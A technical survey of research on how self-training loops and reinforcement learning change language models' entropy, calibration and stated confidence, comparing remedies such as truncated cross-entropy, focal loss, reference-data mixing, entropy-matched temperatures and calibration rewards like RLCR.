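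He et al. tested an intermediate case, in which the model checks its own work. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote solutions, judged each one in a separate prompt, and trained on its own verdicts. For both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy rose higher than with the log-probability reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the model began to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their reliability then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising.

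The study classes this as an external reward because arithmetic determines which answers are correct, but the model still does the judging. The quality of its judging affected the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80% and worked with both checking prompts tested, while the untuned version worked with only one.

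## Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, round after round

Rewards for agreement or certainty concentrate a model's output distribution because they favour the answers it already gives most often. Plain fine-tuning on sampled answers does not favour them. If the samples come exactly from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient is zero, so the objective itself does not push confidence up. Confidence still rose in the loop that Sumit and colleagues studied, and they traced most of the rise to two ordinary training settings.

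### An average push of zero

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the standard loss, follows the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y)$ for each training answer. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

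Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on the most likely token raises its logit by 0.3, and training on either of the others lowers that logit by 0.7. The model samples the most likely token 70% of the time, so these changes average to zero. Wang and colleagues proved the same cancellation for rollouts with equal advantages.

Training a model on single sampled answers can lower its entropy even when the random changes in its probabilities average to zero. Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers on each of many questions, so its entropy on each question is 0.69 nats. Training on one sampled answer per question then moves every split to 60/40, half of them towards one answer and half towards the other. The changes cancel out on average, but the entropy on each question falls by 0.02 nats. If the model fits the samples harder and every split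 moves twice as far, to 70/30, the entropy falls by 0.08 nats, four times as much.

### Five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B

In the standard version of this loop, Qwen3-1.7B answered the 3,000 factual questions in at most 32 tokens each, with its reasoning mode switched off. Sumit and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the answers for two passes, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights). They ran the standard loop and the main variants with three random seeds each.

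They tested every model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training pool. Confidence was the token probability of the chosen option letter, corrected for any general preference for one letter. They kept the log-probabilities at full precision because the starting model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the questions, so rounding could have created many ties.

The team calibrated the starting model first, because it was so overconfident that any softening of its predictions would lower its raw ECE. They fitted a temperature to it on half of the questions, applied the same temperature to the model after five rounds, and subtracted accuracy from mean confidence on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They call this difference calibration drift, and a positive value means the model has become overconfident relative to its calibrated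 start.

Accuracy barely changed over the five rounds, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704. Average entropy in the generated answers fell by 60% in four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Drift reached +0.049. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015 because mean confidence was already close to 1.

The damage was concentrated among the model's most confident answers. Accuracy in the most confident fifth fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more mistakes in 120 questions. Average precision, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, fell from 0.782 to 0.741. This drop was statistically clear in each of the three seeds, though all three used the same 600 questions. AUROC reflected little of this because it weights all pairs of right and wrong answers equally.

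These results cover one small model and confidence read from option letters. Confidence in open-ended answers may behave differently.

### Repeated answers and truncated sampling

The standard loop violates two assumptions of the zero-gradient argument. It trains on each sampled answer twice, and it samples with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, so the answers are not exact samples from the model's full distribution. Sumit and colleagues changed each setting separately and then both together.

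| Training loop | Entropy lost per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 20.5% |
| Two passes, no top-p | 14.4% |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers, top-p 0.95 | 11.9% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 5.6% |
| One pass, no top-p | None |

Two passes over half the answers lowered entropy about twice as much per round as one pass over all of them, although both take the same number of updates. Repetition therefore affects entropy separately from the amount of training.

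Truncation becomes more severe as the model sharpens. Top-p sampling always picks the most likely token when that token has a probability of at least 0.95. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. The share of the model's entropy that remained after the cutoff fell from 81% to 64%.

In a single run with one pass and no cutoff, entropy was 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, as the argument implies. The run ended with a drift of −0.073, so the model had become underconfident on the multiple-choice questions while the entropy of its generated answers stayed flat. A developer who tracked only that entropy would have missed the change.

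### Remedies that act on the loss or the samples

Some remedies give less weight to tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, proposed truncated cross-entropy, which ignores a training token if its probability $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.9:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

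Suppose the most likely token at some position has a probability of 0.92. Training ignores that token when the sampler picks it, but lowers its probability when the sampler picks a different one. On average, this makes the model less confident, which offsets some of the sharpening.

The focal loss, which *ForTIFAI* also studies, reduces the weight gradually:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p.$$

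The zero-gradient argument does not apply to the focal loss. If the correct probabilities for two tokens are 90% and 10%, the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest when the model predicts about 70% and 30%. Training a calibrated model on exact samples with this loss would therefore make it underconfident.

Sumit and colleagues compared these losses with several other changes to the loop. Accuracy stayed between 56.2% and 57.3% in every row of the table. "Exact samples" are answers sampled without top-p, and reference answers are the correct answers supplied with the datasets.

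| Change to the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 0.711 | 86.7% |
| None (standard loop) | 3 | 80% | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass | 3 | 94% | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Random half of the answers | 3 | 88% | −0.003 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 3 | 83% | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
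| Entropy bonus | 3 | 86% | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | 3 | 97% | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | 3 | 90% | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Four exact samples per question | 1 | 92% | −0.129 | 0.737 | – |
| Half reference answers | 3 | 131% | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% |
| Most confident half of the answers | 1 | 83% | +0.046 | 0.725 | – |

Training for one pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus each kept the model nearly as well calibrated as it was at the start, but none clearly improved its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The focal loss and two samples per question each improved the ranking but made the model underconfident.

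Some of the focal loss's advantage may come from training the model less. AUROC with the focal loss was only about 0.02 higher than when the loop trained on a random half of the answers, and three seeds are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Sumit and colleagues also didn't correct their significance tests for the many comparisons they made.

They suggest that training raises confidence when it fits tokens the model already predicts confidently, and lowers it when it shifts weight to uncertain tokens. Training on several different answers to the same question shifts weight in this way, which would explain why four samples led to more underconfidence than two. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the zero-gradient argument predicts no drift in either direction.

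Entropy in the generated answers poorly predicted drift. Truncated cross-entropy and selecting the most confident half both kept 83% of the entropy per round, yet the model ended slightly underconfident in one loop and clearly overconfident in the other.

The original evidence for truncated cross-entropy is knowledge and benchmark scores, not calibration. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models in stages, regenerating the earlier data at each stage and adding fresh human text. They measured how long a model could still tell true continuations of its training text from false ones at least 75% of the time. With truncated cross-entropy, Llama-3.2-1B met that threshold for 2.3 times as long on repeatedly regenerated data, though they give the figure as 1.7 times in the paper's conclusion.

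Part of the new loss's benefit is unrelated to generated data. After training only on human text, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 67.8% on three tests with the new loss and 65.9% with ordinary cross-entropy. After five stages with generated text, the averages were 61.1% and 59.4%. The new loss's lead grew only on the knowledge test, from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

### Training on the most confident answers

One way to try to remove mistakes is to keep only the answers in which a model has most confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that this filtering can prevent collapse, the progressive decline of models that train on generated data. In their setting, the original model scores several candidate answers to each prompt and stays fixed while later models change.

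In the test by Sumit and colleagues, the current model judged its own answers, one per question. Keeping the more confident half led to a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half, and lowered entropy faster. The team describes this result as a warning because it comes from one seed and one selection rule. The direction makes sense, though, because selecting by confidence trains the model on its most predictable answers and removes the uncertain ones that would have balanced them in the zero-gradient argument.

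*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows how biased selection can cause collapse in a simplified mathematical model. The data follow a bell curve, and each round keeps only the samples near a preferred point. Keeping the half of the samples nearest the centre of the curve cuts the variance to about 14% of its previous value. The paper proves that biased selection can shrink the variance even when each round adds new samples to the old ones instead of replacing them, a setup that is otherwise stable.

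The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the filter. A fixed judge does not grow more confident as the model does, but it can still share the model's original errors. On those questions, filtering would favour the wrong answer. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found, according to Sumit and colleagues' summary, that gains from an external verifier level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

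### Mixing in reference answers

The usual defence against collapse is to add real data. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, raw ECE fell by 0.072, but measured from a calibrated start, the model had become underconfident by 0.190, the largest drift of any variant they ran with three seeds. Accuracy on the exam questions stayed at 56.9%, so even the correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions did not improve it. In a single run with a quarter of the answers replaced, the model became underconfident by 0.139.

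Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, offers a general explanation of why outside data keep entropy up. If a model learns to reproduce $m$ sampled answers exactly, at most $m$ different answers remain, so its entropy over whole answers is at most $\ln m$. This is 0.69 nats for two samples and zero for one. Now suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the training data comes from an outside source with entropy $H_{\text{out}}$, which Chen calls an entropy reservoir. The entropy of the mixture is then at least

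$$\lambda\,H_{\text{out}},$$

and a model that fits the mixture closely should stay near or above this floor. If 10% of the data come from a source with an entropy of 5 nats, the floor is 0.5 nats. The same inequality covers other remedies. An entropy bonus or label smoothing corresponds to a reservoir in which every token is equally likely, and training on a stronger model's answers uses that model as the reservoir.

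When a question has one reference answer, the reservoir has no entropy and the floor is zero. But if the model samples a different answer, the mixture gives each answer half the weight and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Such disagreements are probably why entropy nearly tripled over four rounds in the loop with reference answers.

Chen's theory is less informative about how fast a model collapses. The value $\ln m$ is an upper limit, so it does not show that a model already below it will keep sharpening. Chen also assumes in the proofs that the slope of the entropy function changes at a bounded rate. This assumption fails when probabilities approach zero, as they do in a collapse. Chen acknowledges that the analysis leaves out top-p and similar cutoffs, which Sumit and colleagues found to matter.

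In one test, Chen repeatedly fine-tuned distilgpt2, a small, old model, on its own continuations of seven short openings such as "The" and "However". The table shows the effect of adding 10% real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, here from Wikipedia. The variety score is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

| How the model wrote its training text | Real text | Perplexity | Variety |
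|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token every time | None | 198 | 0.04 |
| Likeliest token every time | 10% | 54 | 0.07 |
| Random sampling | None | 99,108 | 0.42 |
| Random sampling | 10% | 60 | 0.44 |

With random sampling and no real text, the model's outputs stayed almost as varied as with real text, but it could no longer predict ordinary English. The exact perplexity means little because its standard deviation across runs was larger than its average. Still, monitoring output variety alone would have missed the failure.

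### Restoring calibration without new labels

If self-training mostly shifts a model's overall confidence, a single new temperature per round should undo the shift. Sumit and colleagues chose this temperature by entropy matching. They used labels only once, to calibrate the starting model. In every later round, they set the temperature so that the model's average entropy over the answer options equalled that of the calibrated starting model. For example, if the starting average is 1.0 nats and a round of training lowers it to 0.9, the method raises the temperature until the average is 1.0 again.

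The table compares ECE after five rounds under the original temperature, the matched temperature, and a temperature refitted on labels.

| Model and loop | Original | Entropy matching | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 1.7B, label smoothing (one seed) | – | 0.102 | 0.081 |
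| 8B, reference answers only (one seed) | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Recalibration did not help in the standard 1.7B loop, because drift had barely affected ECE. It helped most where a remedy had made the model underconfident. Focal loss followed by entropy matching gave an ECE close to the standard loop's and a better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750 after recalibration, compared with 0.699 for the recalibrated standard loop.

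The matched temperature gave an ECE within 0.010 of the one obtained with labels in every 1.7B loop except the one with label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability on every token. This probably changes the shape of the distribution, and a single temperature can restore the average entropy without restoring that shape.

Entropy matching also assumes that the model should stay as uncertain as it was at the start. That suited these loops, because accuracy hardly changed. If a model had become more accurate, higher confidence would be justified, but entropy matching would still remove it.

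Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, analysed this problem in the method that entropy matching adapts. The method sets a fine-tuned model's temperature so that its probabilities resemble those of its pretrained version, which is usually better calibrated. The problem arises on questions that the two versions answer differently. Suppose they disagree on 40% of questions, and on those the pretrained version is right 20% of the time and the fine-tuned one 70%. Copying the pretrained version's confidence would make the fine-tuned model underconfident by 0.5 on those questions and by 0.2 overall.

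Disagreements can also push the fitted temperature up without limit. If the pretrained version gave the fine-tuned model's top answer less than 50% probability on a two-option question, the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes the options equally likely. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it can fail with three or more, for example when the pretrained version's top answer is a close second in the fine-tuned model.

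Luo and colleagues address this by fitting the temperature only on questions where the two versions agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this lowered average ECE over 57 exam subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for a temperature fitted on labels. *DiCal* (2026) reports a further improvement with a method that also tracks changes in the model's internal processing. On the same exam, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 10.8% without correction, 7.8% with Luo and colleagues' method, and 2.9% with the new one. Fitting on agreements avoids the systematic underconfidence, but it provides no evidence about the answers that changed, which are the ones that learning or new errors affect.

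In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of self-improvement, in which a model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer and revises it over several rounds. The weights do not change between rounds, even in a variant that starts from a fine-tuned model. ECE tended to rise with the number of rounds in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate. A model can therefore become overconfident by rereading its own output, without being trained on it.

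Huang and colleagues compared calibrating before the revisions, after each one, and once at the end. The abstract recommends calibrating after each revision, but the results and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end, which gave the lowest ECE. Huang and colleagues suggest that each new revision partly undoes the previous correction. In a training loop, a temperature from an earlier round may no longer fit, so it makes sense to recalibrate the model that will be used.

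### Losses that average accuracy hides

The stable accuracy in the Qwen3-1.7B loop may depend on how little text the model trained on. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models for three rounds, each on one billion tokens the models had generated themselves. When the models generated this text from an empty prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9% to 58.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 63.6% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In a control run, one billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6%, so the training settings did not cause the drop. The study did not measure entropy or calibration.

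A model can slowly get worse even when the expected gradient is zero. The updates are then random, and most random changes to a well-trained model make it worse. Without outside data, nothing in the loop reverses them.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested selection by confidence on the smaller model. They generated three times as much text as they needed and kept the third that the model found most predictable. After one round, the average score was 59.8%, compared with 59.5% without selection and 59.9% before training. Keeping the middle third instead gave 59.9%. Selection may have avoided a small loss, but it did not raise the score above its starting point. The variety of the generated text had no consistent relationship with benchmark scores, so it did not explain the decline.

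An unchanged average can also hide many gains and losses on individual problems. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own maths solutions. One version trained on solutions that matched the majority answer, and another on solutions that matched the known answer. They followed 1,163 problems that the starting model solved only some of the time. After training, the majority-vote version usually failed 88 problems that the model had usually solved before. The known-answer version usually failed 106 such problems, even though its average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. Repeated tests of an untrained copy produced a median of only 8 such losses.

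In three runs that differed only in the seed, majority-vote fine-tuning changed accuracy on 60 competition problems by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A developer who did only one run could have concluded that the method worked or that it did harm, depending on the seed.

Individual losses are also easy to mismeasure. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice on the same 200 problems, taking the most likely token at every step. In the second run, the model failed nine problems it had solved in the first and solved six it had failed. Most of these changes came from how the server grouped requests. When they instead estimated each problem's success rate from 128 samples, the apparent changes fell to one loss and no gains.

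## What reinforcement learning does to calibration and stated confidence

Reinforcement learning with checked answers raises the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, so the model becomes more confident by that measure. Agreement among its samples and its stated confidence can change differently, so each needs a separate comparison.

### Token probabilities

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO four times, changing only the entropy control: no entropy bonus, bonus weights of 0.001 and 0.002, and a weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy. To compare calibration, they measured the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had the higher average. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap. The negative weight strengthened both effects and the positive weights weakened them, so the runs that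 lost the most entropy also looked the most overconfident.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly minus the policy entropy. A run with lower entropy will therefore show higher log-probabilities whether or not its calibration is worse. The gap between right and wrong responses also narrows partly because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero. If the averages for right and wrong responses move from −0.3 and −0.5 to −0.03 and −0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but confidence may still rank the answers just as well. The comparison doesn't report ECE or AUROC, which could have shown whether calibration or ranking got worse.

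Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, with its reasoning mode off. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the expected calibration error of token-probability confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749, meaning that confidence distinguished correct answers from mistakes less well than before.

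ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so the team also computed a version that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, it cannot exceed the full ECE, so the reported values must use a different weighting. The AIME 2024 figures also conflict. Average confidence ended above 0.98 and accuracy at 42.5%, which implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the results table gives 0.370. These discrepancies make the size of the changes less credible than their direction.

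### Agreement among samples

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from studies of preference training, an older kind of post-training that makes a model favour responses people like. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured agreement confidence by sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Across more than 650 tests, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while models with further training were often overconfident.

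The study attributes the difference to the training loss. If a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its pretraining loss, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Rewarding preferred or correct responses does not push the model to make this correction. Results from three versions of Mistral-7B are consistent with this explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

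*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base model was. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, so the format could partly explain the differences they found.

Step-by-step reasoning also changes how often a model's answers agree, even when the weights stay the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school maths problems, because the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The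 rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. A comparison between a base model that answers directly and a trained model that reasons therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

Answers that most of a model's samples agree on can also often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

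### Stated confidence before and after training

Like Ma and colleagues, two other groups measured the confidence that models state in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on either maths or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths. The table shows the effect of ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards.

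| Study and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Maths | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
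| Damani and colleagues, maths | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Eight other datasets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

ECE fell in the subject the model trained on and rose everywhere else. The HotpotQA figures suggest that ECE fell there only because more of the model's answers were right. If a model's stated confidence is 100% on every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. After training, the error rate was 37.0% on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the other datasets, and the ECE was 0.37 and 0.46 respectively. The trained model's stated confidence must therefore have been close to 100% almost every time, including when the evidence was missing.

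Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B were already overconfident before training. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from these models, fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not teach doubt

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer earns 1 whether the model adds that it is certain or that it is 30% sure. The reward does not directly push the model towards certainty. If the model states its confidence after its answer, the answer has already determined the reward, so the effects of different confidence values cancel on average, as they do for tokens with equal advantages. Stated confidence can still change indirectly, because the same weights produce the answer and the confidence. In Damani and colleagues' ordinary runs, the model stated its confidence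 only in the tests, not during training.

The reward does discourage refusing to answer. A refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero, so any guess with some chance of success earns more on average. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" in seven of eight rollouts and guesses correctly in the eighth. GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. If the model refuses in all eight, every advantage is zero, so refusing isn't reinforced even when it was sensible.

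The reward therefore favors guessing, even on questions the model cannot answer. According to Damani and colleagues' summary, the 2025 benchmark *AbstentionBench* found that language models have trouble abstaining when they should, and that fine-tuning for reasoning often makes this worse. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the reward as the cause, because the finding covers reasoning fine-tuning in general.

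### Rewards for honest confidence

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani and colleagues, has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared error is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For an answer that is right 30% of the time, stating 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 and an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. Stating 1 gives an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

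In general, an honest statement about an answer with success probability $p$ earns

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, the honest 30% answer would earn −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would bring this problem back even with the correctness term. The honest 30% answer would then earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, still less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

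The next table compares ordinary training with RLCR.

| Study and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
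| Damani and colleagues, maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Maths | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Eight other datasets | 43.9% → 44.0% | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Maths | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.75 |

Calibration improved in every comparison, with little loss of accuracy. But outside the training distribution, expected calibration error (ECE) was still between 0.21 and 0.31, so a user could not assume that the stated confidence levels were accurate on a new subject.

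The RLCR model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, which could explain some of the gain. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the ordinary model and removing it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

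A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it requires running a second large model.

More accurate confidence scores can help with refusals, because a user can discard answers that score below a threshold. This does not work if the model gives every answer full confidence. But RLCR does not reward refusing. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero reward, and a guess with an accurate probability gets slightly more on average, so the model should keep guessing and give its guesses low confidence.

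### Does honesty cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that calibration rewards such as RLCR force a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. The gap is smaller in their averages over five benchmarks, where RLCR scored 56.5% and GRPO scored 60.4% when it only had to answer. GRPO scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of the 3.9-point gap appears even without RLCR training.

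They argue on theoretical grounds that improving accuracy conflicts with calibrating an overconfident model. If correct responses also tend to be the confident ones, making them more likely raises average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. The proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, so it leaves out the effect of rising accuracy, which also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

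DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It rewards the confidence tokens separately, for closeness to a target that mixes the response's own correctness with the group's success rate. In the paper that introduced it, DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR in maths (64.7% against 65.3%), and its ECE on other subjects was about the same as RLCR's, at 0.32. DCPO's advantage in accuracy may depend on the training setup.

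### When the algorithm spoils the reward

A reward that favours honest probabilities can still produce an overconfident model. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Such outcomes are partly random, so the best prediction is often a probability well away from 0 and 1. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Training with GRPO produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. PPO, RLOO, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the rewards all produced an ECE of 0.04 or below, with nearly the same accuracy.

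Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation upsets the balance that keeps stated probabilities accurate. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's rollouts state values close to 0.8. Stating a slightly higher value gains 1.25 units of reward per unit of probability if the event happens and loses 5 if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the gain (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the loss (0.2 × 5 = 1) cancel, so the model stays at 0.8. But all rollouts in a group face the same outcome, and their rewards are four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The upward push then has a weight of 0.8 and the downward push only 0.2, so the model drifts towards certainty.

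In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO moved every prediction to the lowest or highest available value, depending on whether the true probability was below or above 0.5. Clipping made almost no difference. These results show that reinforcement learning does not have to cause overconfidence, but they concern predictions of random events under a calibration reward, not right-or-wrong rewards in maths. *AlphaBet* (2026), on forecasting agents, also drops the division and proves that, with several possible outcomes, the division can sharpen the distribution, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes.

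### Confidence values the model rarely tries

RLCR can reinforce only the confidence values that appear in rollouts. Suppose a model states 0.95 with probability 98% and 0.3 with probability 2%, on answers that are right 30% of the time. In 85% of groups of eight rollouts, 0.3 never appears. On average, the gradient that raises the logit of 0.3 is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often. It is weaker because the plain policy gradient weights each value by its probability, as Wang and colleagues derive for confidence values.

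In their RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low and the model kept using only a few confidence values. It solved 39.1% fewer problems on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They conclude that RLCR shifts average confidence without teaching the model to separate right answers from wrong ones, and their training curve shows no rise in AUROC. This conclusion is too strong, because AUROC on their maths benchmarks was 0.72 for the starting model and 0.82 after RLCR.

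A remedy called CalibSFT fine-tunes the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Each target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question over 50 samples and the response's correctness, scored 1 or 0. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. CalibSFT followed by RLCR lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 in maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 elsewhere, and raised accuracy by nearly 2 points in both.

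*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDO, a method that measures confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of sampling a number. Training can adjust this relative probability directly by gradient descent. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared in maths and code, and that it improved decisions about when to abstain.

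### One phenomenon or two?

Low policy entropy and high token-probability confidence are largely the same thing, because both mean that the next-token distributions are concentrated. High stated confidence is a separate phenomenon that existed before reinforcement learning, and RLCR can correct much of it even while the entropy of the confidence tokens stays low.

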